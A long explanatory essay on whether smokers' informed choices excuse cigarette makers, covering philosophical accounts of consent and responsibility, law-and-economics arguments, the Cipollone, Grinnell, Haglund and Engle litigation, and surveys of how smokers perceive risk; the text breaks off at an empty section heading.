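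Hanson and Kysar's argument starts from the seller's incentives. If marketing lowers buyers' estimate of their expected loss from $10 to $1, they will pay up to $9 more for the same product. A firm that doesn't do this will lose business to rivals that do, so the market favours manipulative practices even if no manager knows any psychology. Earlier scholars had asked whether consumers naturally overestimate or underestimate risks. Hanson and Kysar think that the research cannot answer this question, and that the answer matters little because sellers will lower consumers' perceptions of risk in either case.

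Hanson and Kysar suggest several ways companies can make people too confident about risks. Advertisements for alcohol and fatty food can show fit, healthy people. A cigar-smoking comedian who lives to a great age can seem to prove that smokers live long and happy lives. Companies could also use an effect that the psychologists Neil Weinstein and William Klein found while trying to make people less optimistic about their health. People who saw a list of the worst risk factors, or an image of a high-risk person, became more confident because they compared themselves with an extreme case. Viscusi had argued that parents became less careful with medicines after manufacturers fitted child-safety caps. Hanson and Kysar reply that if regulators can make people too confident by accident, companies can surely do it deliberately.

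Hanson and Kysar present these examples as illustrations of what to expect in a market, not as firm predictions, and competition may not always work as they describe. A company with a safer product has a reason to remind buyers of the danger, but it may hesitate if the reminder would discourage them from buying any product of that kind. In a companion article, Hanson and Kysar offered evidence from marketing practice and named the cigarette industry as the one that had depended most on manipulation.

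Their theory also challenges the claim that a seller who deceives customers loses the defence. If competition makes sellers manipulate customers whether or not they intend to, the claim no longer distinguishes dishonest companies from ordinary ones. In a third article, Hanson and Kysar (2000) defended a broader remedy, enterprise liability, which makes manufacturers pay for the injuries their products cause without proof that they did anything wrong. Under this remedy, whether a particular buyer consented is largely irrelevant.

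### Would any purchase pass?

The main objection to requiring valid consent is that almost no purchase would meet the conditions. Feinberg himself concludes that hardly any choice is perfectly voluntary. The chooser would have to be competent, free of coercion and subtle manipulation, and not mistaken about the facts or likely consequences. He also could not be acting on impulse, tired, agitated, in pain, affected by drink or short of time. By this standard, nobody with a headache could voluntarily take an aspirin, and every losing bet would be involuntary, because the gambler was mistaken about the result.

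Feinberg replies with a sliding scale, on which the standard for consent rises with the stakes. A tired shopper who buys a bar of chocolate on impulse has consented well enough, because little is at stake. The capacity required also depends on the stakes. Feinberg observes that a person with a severe intellectual disability can make a perfectly voluntary choice of chocolate ice cream over vanilla. By the same reasoning, a 14-year-old may be able to choose a snack but not a habit that could kill her. Santa Clara University's *Voluntary Health Risks* similarly cites adolescents' limited ability to make informed choices as a reason not to hold smokers fully responsible for their illnesses.

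Feinberg refuses to raise the standard merely because the pleasure seems not worth the danger. This guards against courts using the scale to strike down any decision they dislike, which defenders of personal choice may fear. He regards gamblers and adventurers who prefer excitement to a long life as choosing voluntarily, even if they seldom deliberate. His account helps smokers less than Goodin's does, because he treats lighting another cigarette against one's better judgment as a weakness of will that can seem fully voluntary.

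The scale is not numerical, and Feinberg doubts that two choices can always be ranked by how voluntary they are. It is also unclear which choice to judge. One cigarette adds very little risk, so the standard for buying it would be low. The decision to start a lasting habit carries a grave and often irreversible risk, so the standard would be very high. Feinberg's treatment of addictive drugs suggests judging the decision to start, which most smokers make as teenagers. With alcohol or fast food, which most customers can give up, it is more reasonable to judge each purchase separately.

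That leaves adults who began smoking as teenagers and still smoke. Feinberg describes a prisoner who has served nine years of a fifty-year sentence and can leave after ten if he joins a dangerous medical experiment. If we take his imprisonment as given, he may agree voluntarily. But compared with a free man's, his alternatives are so bad that his agreement is hardly free. Similarly, an addicted smoker's next purchase may be sensible given the craving, but it is much less free than a choice made without one. A company that helped to create the craving has little right to insist that the court take it as given.

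## The view that sellers stay responsible even for informed choices

Some philosophers, lawyers and public-health writers hold that a seller has duties about how dangerous its product is as well as about what it tells buyers, and that a buyer's consent does not cancel those duties. On this view, a cigarette company still owes these duties to a smoker who meets every condition that Feinberg and Goodin set for consent.

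### Scanlon's town and its hazardous waste

In *The Significance of Choice* (1988), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a town whose officials must move hazardous waste from an illegal dump near people's homes before it seeps into the water supply. Digging it up will release dangerous chemicals into the air. The officials pick a remote site, fence off both sites, post signs, wet the waste down, carry it in covered trucks when few people are out, and warn everyone to stay indoors. A few unusually sensitive residents breathe the chemicals anyway and suffer lung damage.

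One victim never heard the warnings and went for his usual walk. Another heard them, but slipped past the guards and climbed the fence out of curiosity. Scanlon stipulates that the town did everything anyone could reasonably expect, so neither has a complaint, but the reasons seem to differ. The walker has none because the town could not have protected him better without enormous expense, whereas the climber seems to have none because she chose to go in. Scanlon calls this explanation of her case the Forfeiture View, which holds that someone who knowingly passes up a chance to avoid a harm cannot complain of it. The personal-choice argument usually relies on this idea, which is *volenti* as a moral principle.

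Scanlon rejects the Forfeiture View using the example of a man who heard the warnings, forgot them, and was exercising in his yard when the trucks went by. The man never decided to take a risk, so he forfeited nothing, yet he seems as responsible for his injury as the climber. Both had a real opportunity to stay safe, under good conditions, and Scanlon concludes that having this choice matters more than making it. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013), he adds the case of a gym that is closing and tells members it will give away anything they leave in their lockers. The gym may give away the tennis racquet of a member who meant to collect it but forgot, even though he never agreed to lose it.

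On Scanlon's account, people value choosing for many reasons, but they do not value an opportunity to get cancer. Being able to avoid a danger is useful to them because it makes the harm less likely, so a warning is one protection among others, like the fence and the covered trucks. The question is then whether the protections together were enough. People know that they sometimes choose badly, even when they know better, so they can reasonably ask for some protection against their own mistakes. How much depends on what they stand to lose and on how much the protection would burden others.

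Suppose the town had saved money by putting up signs but no fence or guards. A curious visitor who walks past the signs chooses as knowingly as the woman who climbed the fence, so under the Forfeiture View neither can complain. On Scanlon's view, the visitor may have a complaint, because the town gave her less protection than it owed. A company that puts an accurate warning on a needlessly dangerous product is in much the same position as this town.

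The theory does not give every injured user a claim. Scanlon thinks a woman who weighs the danger against her age and health, then goes out to work on a project she values, is fully responsible for the result. He also thinks a climbing gym's waiver can bind a customer who was too busy trying to impress his companion to read it, provided he should have understood what he was signing.

Voorhoeve, in *Scanlon on substantive responsibility*, agrees with Scanlon that what matters is the value of people's opportunities, but thinks Scanlon measures it wrongly. Voorhoeve would ask how well placed a person is to avoid bad outcomes, given how she is disposed to choose. A warning that protects most gamblers might then not be enough for one inclined to chase losses. Voorhoeve also cites studies in which people gave priority to preventing harms that victims could not avoid by choosing well, but were still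 willing to spend significant amounts to prevent avoidable ones. These answers suggest most people think a victim's choice weakens a claim to protection without cancelling it.

The political philosopher Zofia Stemplowska objects to both accounts in *Harmful Choices* (2013). She argues that neither can explain why choice matters in certain policy cases unless people control their choices more fully than Scanlon and Voorhoeve assume. In her view, choice matters partly because it allows people to treat others as they are due, or fail to do so. A seller could use this point against a user who ignores an easy precaution and expects other customers to cover the loss.

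### The cheapest avoider of losses

Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor who later became a federal judge, wanted the law to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls his 1970 book on the subject the most important work of tort theory in fifty years. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) write in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* that this goal suggests placing the cost of an accident on the party who can avoid it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent the accident whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

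Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, give the example of a $100 accident that the injurer could prevent for $5 and the victim for $50. If the victim's carelessness bars any claim, the injurer can skip the $5 precaution, knowing that the victim will either spend the $50 or have no case. If the victim spends the $50, preventing the accident costs $45 more than necessary. Traditional assumption of risk creates the same problem, because it also bars the whole claim.

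Under the usual test for negligence, which comes from the American judge Learned Hand, a defendant is careless if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Calabresi and Hirschoff would have courts skip that calculation and ask only which party was better placed to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison. For a mass-produced product, this is often the maker, which can study thousands of injuries and redesign every unit. Even a buyer who fully understands the danger can often only take care or go without the product.

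The same test sometimes puts the loss on the user. Once a car has seat belts, the passenger can avoid many injuries more cheaply than anyone else. *Assumption of Risk and Abnormally Dangerous Activities* builds on Calabresi and Hirschoff's suggestion that assumption of risk has always been a kind of strict liability for plaintiffs. On this reading, plaintiffs may have to bear a loss even if it was sensible to take the risk, which helps sellers more than comparative fault usually does.

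If nobody can tell who could prevent an accident at the lowest cost, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost of the accident on whoever can most easily persuade the other side to act. This favours holding the company responsible, because it can offer a discount to customers who take a safety course, while a million customers cannot easily get together to pay for a new design.

### What a $2 change is worth

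American courts make a similar comparison when they use the risk-utility test for design defects. They consider whether the harm a safer design would have prevented outweighs its added cost and any loss of usefulness.

Suppose a company sells 1,000,000 units and could make each one safer for $2. The change would cost $2,000,000 and prevent four injuries costing $1,000,000 each, so it would save twice what it cost. This would be true even if every buyer had read an accurate warning and bought the product anyway.

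Polinsky and Shavell's market argument suggests that informed buyers would have demanded the change themselves. As with the $4 guard, the argument fails when buyers underestimate their own risk, even if they know the product is dangerous. Here, only buyers who recognise at least half the risk would pay for the change. Buyers may also have had no safer version to choose.

The defence a court allows affects whether the company makes the change. Skipping it saves $2,000,000. If the company must pay for all four injuries, it then owes $4,000,000, and if the buyers' consent bars their claims, it owes nothing. Under pure comparative fault, with 80% of the blame on the users, it owes $800,000 and still comes out ahead. Assuming that every victim sues, and ignoring legal costs and damage to its reputation, the company saves money by making the change only if juries assign it more than half of the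 blame. A jury can therefore divide blame fairly and still leave the company with a financial reason to skip a worthwhile improvement.

The test can also favour the seller. If the change reduced each user's enjoyment by $3, its real cost would be $5 a unit, and the original design would pass. Consumers' knowledge still matters in law, since the third *Restatement* treats the obviousness of a danger as relevant to whether a design is defective, though not as a complete defence.

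Suppose the unimproved product causes ten injuries, and preventing the other six would cost more than the harm they cause. Calabresi and Hirschoff point out that the negligence rule leaves these losses with the victims, while a reversed rule would shift them to the injurer. In theory, both rules would lead people to prevent the same accidents, so the choice between them is a question of fairness. The buyer's consent has more force here, especially if she paid a lower price because the company did not have to insure her.

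### The case for banning cigarettes

Each buyer in the example accepts a 4 in 1,000,000 chance of a preventable injury, but the company can expect about four such injuries among its customers. Public-health advocates likewise judge products by their total effect on everyone who uses them. *The case for banning cigarettes* (Grill and Voigt, 2015) applies this approach to a complete ban on sales. Lifelong smokers lose about ten years of life on average, and the article puts expected tobacco deaths this century at one billion.

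Grill and Voigt accept that a smoker's choice deserves respect, and they do not rest their case on defects in consent, which they think Goodin overstated. In one study, almost 40% of daily smokers did not meet the criteria for nicotine dependence. His demand that smokers appreciate the risks emotionally would also disqualify most of life's important decisions, including whether to have children.

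Their main premise is that a harm remains bad even if the person freely accepted the risk. A man who gives a kidney to a relative accepts the risk of complications, but they are no less bad if they occur. They also borrow an example from the philosopher Jason Hanna, in which a reckless hiker chooses not to find out which bridges are dangerous and later steps on to one of them. If voluntary risks did not count, a bystander would have no reason to stop him. The example shows that the harm still matters, but not that force is justified against someone who knows the bridge is dangerous and wants to cross.

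Grill and Voigt therefore weigh the harm against the freedom lost. They count two things against a ban, the pleasure some smokers would lose, including people who enjoy a few cigars a year, and the disrespect to the choices of those who want to continue. They count longer and healthier lives in its favour, as well as less inequality, since 30% of people in routine and manual jobs in Britain smoked, compared with 16% of managers and professionals. Surveys in several places found that between 25% and 38% of smokers would support a ban. Future generations, who would grow up without cigarettes, would lose even less. Grill and Voigt conclude that the balance strongly favours a ban.

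The philosopher Sarah Conly argues more bluntly in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that people reason badly about how to reach their own goals, so a government that bans cigarettes helps them reach those goals. Grill and Voigt reply that she too quickly dismisses the pleasure of smoking, which could make light smoking reasonable for some people. They also think that people's choices deserve respect even when those choices are bad for them, whereas Conly respects autonomy only when it helps people reach some other goal.

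Conly (2016), in a reply also titled *The case for banning cigarettes*, agrees that a ban is morally permissible but finds the original paper's justification unclear. The original paper gives no scale for comparing a lost freedom with a year of life, and it concedes that readers may weigh the two differently. Halliday (2016), in *Tobacco bans and smokers' autonomy*, says that whether a ban is justified depends largely on how much smokers gain from stopping and on how morally objectionable it is for a government to force them to stop when it could use milder policies.

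Halliday's second question points to a gap in the case for a ban. Grill and Voigt assume that a ban would work, with no smuggling or black market, and compare it only with the present situation. A ban could be better than doing nothing but worse than higher taxes or a shift to safer sources of nicotine. The argument also does not show that a company should compensate any particular smoker, because a government can ban a product for the sake of the whole population without deciding who wronged whom.

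### Skiing, alcohol and the user's agency

Defenders of personal choice object that this way of thinking treats people who make decisions as statistics. An article published by the Cato Institute describes injuries as a by-product of activities that people pursue for their benefits. In this view, people take on risk until the extra pleasure no longer exceeds the extra danger, so the number of injuries does not show that anyone chose badly. By this reasoning, condemning cigarettes for their total injuries would also mean condemning skiing and alcohol.

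Scanlon's theory can accommodate this point, because it counts the value of choosing as well as the harm. He thinks that restricting people for their own good is likely to seem justified under four conditions: the possible loss is very serious, people are badly placed to avoid it by choosing, the choice has little personal meaning for them, and the mistake is common enough that a rule does not mark any group as inferior. A ban on skiing would do badly on the third condition, since people express their tastes and test their courage by skiing. Cigarettes are harder to judge. Some smokers do attach meaning to smoking, and because poorer people smoke more, a ban could seem to label them incompetent. Grill and Voigt use the same difference in smoking rates to argue that a ban would reduce inequality.

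Supporters of the risk-utility test can answer the objection more easily, by distinguishing the hazards that belong to a valued activity from those that a maker could remove without spoiling it. Skiers want speed and steep slopes, so they would value a safer mountain without these much less. But hardly anyone wants a ski binding that fails to release in a fall, and a skier who knows about the fault may use it only because the shop has nothing better. Drinkers want the alcohol in whiskey but not the fusel oil. Under the test, makers are responsible for the faulty binding and the fusel oil, but not for the dangers inherent in skiing and drinking whiskey.

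A ban has no such built-in limit, because it removes the whole product. Grill and Voigt answer that advocates must argue for each ban separately, and that their case relies on a combination of high long-term risk and strong addictiveness that few other products share. That combination is a good reason to treat skiing differently, but a weaker one for alcohol, which some people drink heavily and find hard to give up. Grill and Voigt suggest that weighing benefits and harms in the same way could help in debates about other substances.

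Whether the hazard of cigarettes is avoidable depends on what smokers want from them. Because nobody can smoke safely, Massachusetts's highest court rejected most uses of the choice defence in a suit by a smoker's widow in 2006. But if smokers mainly want nicotine, and a device can deliver it without burning tobacco, much of the danger is avoidable, as it is with a faulty binding. Grill and Voigt thought in 2015 that there was a decent chance e-cigarettes would prove much less harmful. A smoker who has tried them and still prefers the taste and ritual of a burning cigarette is closer to the skier, because she wants the dangerous version itself.

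## Smokers' choice as a defence in American tobacco trials

Smokers and their families have sued American cigarette companies in three waves, beginning in the 1950s, the 1980s and the 1990s. The companies won nearly every case in the first two waves. The argument that smokers had chosen the risk mattered much more in the second wave than in the first.

The first suits followed research in the early 1950s that linked cigarettes to lung cancer. The companies denied the link and argued that, if it existed, they could not have foreseen it. In 1960 a federal jury in Miami found that Lucky Strikes had caused Edwin Green's lung cancer, but that the American Tobacco Company could not have known of the danger before he fell ill. His family eventually lost the case. Many other plaintiffs gave up before trial because the companies contested every suit and would not settle.

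By the 1980s the medical evidence against smoking was overwhelming, and under comparative fault a careless smoker might still recover some damages. But a federal law had required a health warning on every pack since 1 January 1966, and courts held that it preempted (overrode) claims that a company's warnings or advertising after that date were inadequate. The label also helped companies prove that smokers knew the danger.

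### Rose Cipollone

The best-known case of the second wave concerned Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey woman who had worried about smoking for years. According to the Third Circuit's 1990 decision in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.*, she began smoking Chesterfields in 1942, when she was 16 or 17. She wanted to look like the film stars in the advertisements, and she took the word "mild" to mean safe. In 1952 Liggett, which made the brand, advertised that a medical specialist had examined Chesterfield smokers for six months and found no harm to the nose, throat and "accessory organs". In 1955 she switched to Liggett's filtered L&M, partly because everyone was changing to filters and partly because she thought the filter would trap "the bad stuff". She later smoked brands made by Philip Morris and Lorillard.

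Rose Cipollone's husband told her from 1947 onwards that smoking was bad for her, and showed her news reports about cancer and heart disease. When she developed a bad cough, apparently before 1966, she prayed to St Jude that she would not get cancer. But she testified that she had not believed smoking would give her the disease, that perhaps she had not wanted to believe it because she found it so hard to stop, and that she thought tobacco companies would not sell something that was really going to kill her. Doctors found lung cancer in 1981 and removed the lung in 1982. She still smoked occasionally in secret until 1983, when she was terminally ill, and died the following year.

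After a four-month trial in 1988, the jury found that Liggett should have warned customers before 1966, and that its failure to do so had contributed to Rose Cipollone's smoking and death. It also found that she had "voluntarily and unreasonably" encountered a known danger, and put 80% of the responsibility on her and 20% on Liggett. New Jersey bars recovery by a plaintiff who is more than 50% at fault, so her husband Antonio, who had continued the suit, won nothing for the failure to warn. Under pure comparative fault, he would have received $80,000, based on the jury's estimate of his own loss. The jury rejected his claims of fraud and conspiracy, but found that Liggett's advertising had broken an express warranty, a promise about the health effects of its cigarettes. It awarded him $400,000 for that, the first damages an American jury had awarded against a cigarette company.

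The Third Circuit set aside both results. The trial judge had let the jury count Mrs Cipollone's smoking up to 1983 against her, but had told it to ignore everything Liggett did after 1965, because of the federal labelling law. The appeal judges thought this unfair and ordered a new trial in which only her conduct before 1966 would count towards her share of the fault. They overturned the $400,000 award because the judge had not let Liggett try to prove that she disbelieved its advertisements and so had not relied on them as a promise. They added that she could not have known the dangers and still have believed the advertisements enough for them to count as a warranty, though the jury had in effect found that she did both. Mrs Cipollone seems to have half-believed both the dangers and the reassurances, but the verdict form gave jurors no way to record this.

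In 1992 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal law blocked some of the remaining claims but not others, including those for fraud and breach of express warranty. The family dropped the case later that year, nine years after filing it, and collected nothing.

### Immunity in California

In 1987 California's legislature turned the choice defence into an immunity for makers of common consumer products that ordinary consumers know to be inherently unsafe. The statute was part of a bargain among trial lawyers, doctors, insurers and manufacturers. Its examples, which included tobacco, came from comment i to section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. A California smoker could therefore lose without the court considering what she had known or whether she could stop, although she could still sue over manufacturing defects and broken express warranties.

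The legislature removed tobacco from the list from 1 January 1998. In 2002 the state's highest court held that the repeal was not retroactive, so companies kept their immunity for what they did between 1988 and 1997, but not for what they did before or after. Someone who had smoked since the 1960s could therefore sue over all but those ten years. The repeal had quick results. In 1999 a San Francisco jury ordered Philip Morris to pay $51.5 million to Patricia Henley, who had begun smoking at 15. Courts later reduced the award to $10.5 million. According to a legal opinion published by the Norwegian government, Henley's lawyers worded their negligence claim to deny in advance the elements of assumption of risk, including that the smoker fully appreciated the danger.

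### What Texans knew in 1952

Wiley Grinnell began smoking Lucky Strikes in 1952, at 19. He developed lung cancer in 1985, sued the American Tobacco Company, and died less than a year after filing. The company argued that it had no duty to warn him because everybody already knew the dangers. The Texas Supreme Court's decision in *American Tobacco Co. v. Grinnell* (1997) depended on what people knew in 1952. The court held that a company can win on common knowledge without a trial only if the danger was so well known in the community that it was beyond dispute.

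The court held that the general health risks met this test. It relied on judicial remarks going back to 1898, decades of books and magazine articles, and testimony from a cancer expert called by Grinnell's own family that most reasonably intelligent adults would have known by the 1950s. The court held that the risk of addiction did not meet the test. A Missouri court had mentioned "tobacco addicts" in 1940, and a *Good Housekeeping* article of 1916 had described people as slaves to cigarettes, but the surgeon general's committee called smoking a habit in 1964, and the surgeon general did not declare nicotine addictive until a 1988 report. The court treated addiction as a separate danger because it makes long and heavy smoking, and so disease, more likely. A teenager who knew that cigarettes were unhealthy but expected to be able to stop whenever he liked therefore accepted a much smaller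 risk than he faced.

The family could therefore pursue its claim that the company should have warned Grinnell about addiction before 1966. The court also held that common knowledge does not defeat a design claim, because it is only one factor in weighing risk against usefulness. The design claim still failed because the family's own experts testified that no available cigarette would have saved him.

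Grinnell's family benefited from having sued early. The Texas statute on inherently unsafe products applies to suits filed since September 1993, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, has held that it bars claims about addiction too. The statute requires only that ordinary consumers know the product is unsafe, not that they know every way it is unsafe. Later plaintiffs in Texas therefore could not use the distinction between general health risks and addiction that had allowed Grinnell's case to proceed.

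### Unproven, yet known to everyone

In *Grinnell*, American Tobacco argued that the danger of smoking had been common knowledge since 1952. When a judge asked the company's lawyer whether smoking was dangerous, the lawyer accepted that there was a statistical "risk factor", but said the company did not agree that smoking causes lung cancer "because we don't know". About two years earlier, the chief executives of the major manufacturers had testified to Congress that nicotine was not addictive. It looks contradictory to say that ordinary people knew in 1952 what the manufacturer still did not know in the 1990s.

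The industry argues that it can deny that smoking causes cancer and still claim that the public believed it did, because the first is a scientific question and the second a historical one. Company counsel told the Texas Supreme Court that common knowledge is an objective test of what the community knows, so even the smoker's own account of his beliefs is irrelevant. The court accepted that the test is objective and held that the industry's continuing denials did not prevent the danger from being common knowledge. American procedure also lets a defendant argue both that a product did no harm and that, if it did, the user knew the risk.

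This defence is a sound reply to a claim under the common-knowledge rule. It is weaker against a particular smoker, because assumption of risk requires that she understood and accepted the danger, and a manufacturer that disputes the danger for decades gives her reasons to doubt it. For example, a 1985 report by the law firm Jones Day for R.J. Reynolds suggested that if a smoker in the mid-1960s had weighed the alleged risks and was not convinced they were real, addiction was irrelevant, because he had no reason to quit. That argument might defeat a claim that addiction kept him smoking, but it concedes that he did not believe in the danger he is supposed to have accepted.

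Plaintiffs face the reverse difficulty, because they argue that the evidence in the 1950s was strong enough that companies should have issued warnings, but that ordinary people had not absorbed it. The two positions are compatible if the companies knew more than their customers. Much therefore depends on surveys of what smokers believed and on evidence of deception, which a federal judge later found in the government's racketeering case against the industry.

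### A reasonable way to smoke

The third wave, from the 1990s onwards, went better for plaintiffs, partly because internal documents had revealed what the companies knew about cancer and nicotine. State governments also sued to recover what they had spent on treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The companies could not argue that the states had chosen to smoke, and Florida's legislature had removed assumption of risk and comparative negligence as defences to the state's claim. The companies settled with Florida in 1997, and in 1998 agreed to pay other states more than $200 billion over 25 years.

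The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court gave the most direct judicial rejection of the smokers' choice defence in *Brenda Haglund, executrix, vs. Philip Morris Incorporated* (2006). Stephen Haglund began smoking Marlboros in 1973 and died of lung cancer in 2000. His widow, Brenda, said he had tried several times to quit, and argued that Philip Morris could have sold a non-addictive cigarette by extracting the nicotine. Under Massachusetts's version of strict liability, a user recovers nothing if he unreasonably uses a product he knows to be defective and dangerous. Her lawyers took the risk of conceding that Stephen had been fully aware of the dangers of addiction and cancer and had acted unreasonably in starting and continuing to smoke, so that the court would have to decide whether the defence applied to cigarettes at all. The trial judge dismissed the case.

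In Haglund v. Philip Morris (2006), the Massachusetts high court reinstated a lawsuit over a smoker's death and rejected the company's defence that he had used cigarettes unreasonably. Chief Justice Margaret Marshall reasoned that the defence exists to encourage people to use products sensibly, so it presupposes that they can. A worker, for example, can choose not to overinflate a tyre. Philip Morris admitted that no cigarette is safe, so a smoker has no reasonable way to smoke, and the defence would penalise him for being a customer. She called it "at the very least perverse" to let the company escape liability by showing only that someone had used its product as intended. Philip Morris compared cigarettes to sugar, suntan oil, guns and aspirin, but Marshall replied that people can use all of these reasonably.

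UPI's *Known smoking dangers said no defense* (2006) reported that a ruling by Massachusetts's highest court barred the defence, and that no other state's highest court was thought to have gone so far. But the court still allowed the defence against a smoker whose conduct was "overwhelmingly unreasonable", such as someone who starts smoking knowing that she has emphysema and that cigarettes will make it worse. The ruling does not cover negligence claims, in which Massachusetts juries can still divide the blame.

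A critic in Reason defended the rejected argument as common sense, arguing that everyone knows cigarettes are dangerous and smokers take the risk voluntarily. Under the ruling, a manufacturer keeps the defence if its product is moderately dangerous but loses it if the product is dangerous however it is used. That makes little sense if the defence rests on respect for choice, because Haglund knew what he was choosing as well as any user of aspirin. It makes more sense if the purpose is to prevent injuries, because once a smoker starts, only the manufacturer can make each cigarette less harmful. Like Calabresi, Marshall was asking who could reduce the danger as well as who had accepted it.

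Massachusetts juries have since made some large awards. LexisNexis (2025) reported a $40.57 million verdict against the country's two largest cigarette companies over a smoker's death from lung cancer. In April 2026 the state's high court refused Philip Morris a new trial in another case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Philip Morris Must Pay $56 Million in Wrongful Death Suit* (2026). The trial judge had already cut that jury's punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, from $1 billion to just over $56 million.

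### Engle and the Florida juries

Florida has produced far more verdicts on smokers' choices than any other state because of a class action that Howard Engle, a doctor who smoked, and others brought in 1994. According to the Florida Supreme Court's *Howard A. Engle, M.D., et al. vs. Liggett Group, Inc., et al* (2006), the trial judge divided the case into phases. In the first, which lasted a year, a jury considered only the companies' conduct and the general effects of smoking, and found against the companies on every count. In the second, it awarded three smokers a total of $12.7 million, after reductions for their comparative fault. It then set punitive damages of $145 billion for the whole class, before any jury had heard what the other smokers knew or why they smoked. An earlier court had estimated the class at 700,000 people, so equal shares would have been about $207,000 each.

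The Florida Supreme Court threw out the $145 billion award as excessive and broke up the class, because questions such as whether smoking had caused a particular person's illness were too individual to decide together. But it let stand the findings that nicotine is addictive and that the companies sold defective cigarettes, were negligent, and concealed information about the dangers. Former class members had a year to file their own suits, in which they could rely on these findings. The Eleventh Circuit (2017), the federal appeals court for Florida, rejected the companies' argument that using the findings of negligence and strict liability in these suits denied them due process.

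In these suits, known as Engle progeny cases, each plaintiff has to prove that the smoker was addicted and that the addiction caused the illness. The jury then decides how much blame the smoker shares. About 250 cases had reached trial by 2019, roughly one for every 2,800 people in the original class. Plaintiffs have won more of them than they have lost, but juries usually assign some of the fault to the smoker, and the shares vary widely. In the first trial, in 2009, a jury put 58% of the fault on Stuart Hess and 42% on Philip Morris. Later that year another jury put 10% on Lucinda Naugle, who had emphysema, and 90% on Philip Morris. In June 2026, according to Law360's *Mealey's Tobacco* (2026), a Tampa jury awarded $220,000 to the estate of a woman who had died at 63 after laryngeal and lung cancer, but held the tobacco company 15% responsible.

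If the court reduces that award by the fault assigned elsewhere, the estate will collect $33,000. Under the 51% bar that Florida adopted in 2023 for newer claims, it would collect nothing. But the Florida Supreme Court held in 2017 that a smoker's own fault does not reduce compensatory damages if the jury finds that the company committed an intentional wrong, such as fraudulent concealment.

The litigation now seems to be winding down. *Trial Schedule for Certain Cases* (2026), from Philip Morris USA's parent company, Altria, listed no Engle case in trial on 27 April 2026 and only one due to start by the end of June.

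### How lawyers argue about choice

Researchers have also used Florida's many trials to study how companies present the defence to juries. In *Big tobacco focuses on the facts to hide the truth*, Risi and Proctor compared 318 closing arguments from 159 Engle progeny trials held between 2008 and 2016. Each side's arguments came to more than 10 million words. They counted the 50,000 most common words and phrases of up to ten words, and scored each in two ways.

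The first score is the share of a term's uses that come from the plaintiffs' side, adjusted for the length of each side's arguments. A score of 0.5 means that both sides use the term equally often, and 0.8 means that plaintiffs' lawyers use it four times as often. One lawyer who speaks at length can distort this score, so the second score measures consistency, as the chance that a randomly chosen plaintiff's closing argument uses the term more often than a randomly chosen defence closing argument. "They", which usually meant the companies, scored 0.96 on the second measure, although plaintiffs' lawyers used it only about twice as often overall.

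Defence lawyers talked about the smoker, using "he", "she", "decision" and "risk". Plaintiffs' lawyers used "customer" almost 20 times as often as defence lawyers, who preferred "smoker", a word that does not imply a seller. Plaintiffs' lawyers said smokers were "killed", while defence lawyers said they "passed away". Plaintiffs' lawyers also used "free choice" 450 times, compared with only 32 times for the defence. They often quoted a 1980 document in which the industry's trade association admitted that it could not defend continued smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted. Defence lawyers argued indirectly that smoking was a free choice. Many accepted that cigarettes are addictive but denied that the smoker in the case had been addicted. They argued that a smoker who had quit had proved she could, and that one who had not had lacked motivation.

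The industry had planned much of this for *Cipollone*. Lawyers who ran mock trials in the early 1980s concluded that they won when jurors focused on the plaintiff's choices and history, and lost when they focused on the company's conduct. The mock jurors rated Rose Cipollone and her family the best witnesses for the defence. In the Florida trials, husbands, sisters and children also helped the defence by testifying that they had begged the smoker to stop, which helped prove that she knew the danger.

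The article discloses that Proctor has testified for plaintiffs in cigarette cases, and its tone is openly hostile to the industry. Other researchers can check the counts, because the data are public, but the interpretation is open to question, since a defendant in any industry has little reason to discuss misconduct that an earlier jury has already established. Risi and Proctor also did not compare the language with trial outcomes, so they cannot say whether any of it persuaded jurors.

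### What a jury's percentage can show

Verdicts are some evidence about responsibility, because jurors hear weeks of testimony about one person's life and one company's conduct. Juries that divide the blame treat the smoker's choice as relevant but not decisive. But verdicts are a poor sample of smokers' cases. Only a few hundred cases have reached juries, and some of those failed for reasons unrelated to choice. One of the three original Engle plaintiffs lost his award because he had sued too late, and a Florida jury rejected a family's claim for the same reason in 2025.

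The percentages also depend on what the law lets jurors consider. The *Cipollone* jury might have chosen a different figure if it had been able to weigh Liggett's conduct after 1965 as well as Mrs Cipollone's. And if the industry's mock trials were accurate, jurors could find the same smoker more or less responsible depending on whether the trial focused on her family or on the company's files.

Comparative fault also limits what a verdict can show about moral blame. The *Cipollone* verdict form required the two shares of fault to total 100% because the court was dividing a single loss. Moral blame does not have to add up this way. A smoker who ignores her husband's warnings and a company that tells her its cigarettes are safe may both be seriously at fault, without either's fault reducing the other's. The court used Rose Cipollone's 80% share to divide Antonio Cipollone's loss, but that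 share does not show that Liggett's failure to warn was only a minor wrong.

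## How well smokers know the risk

Nearly all smokers know that cigarettes can cause lung cancer, but they may not know how likely it is. The tobacco companies' best evidence on this point comes from Viscusi, the economist whose book Sullum used to defend smokers. His *Do Smokers Underestimate Risks?* (1990) uses a national telephone survey in which interviewers asked 3,119 people how many out of 100 cigarette smokers "will get lung cancer because they smoke". The average answer was 43. Smokers gave slightly lower figures than non-smokers, but both groups were far above the 6 to 13 that Viscusi later gave as the scientific range.

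People who gave higher estimates of the risk were also less likely to smoke, so Viscusi concluded that the answers reflected beliefs that people acted on. He calculated that cigarette taxes discouraged smoking about as much as doubling the perceived risk of lung cancer would. On these figures, smokers did not underestimate the risk, so a tax meant to make up for their ignorance would be unwarranted. In court, the figures imply that a typical smoker accepted a bigger risk than she actually ran.

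### Who paid for the surveys

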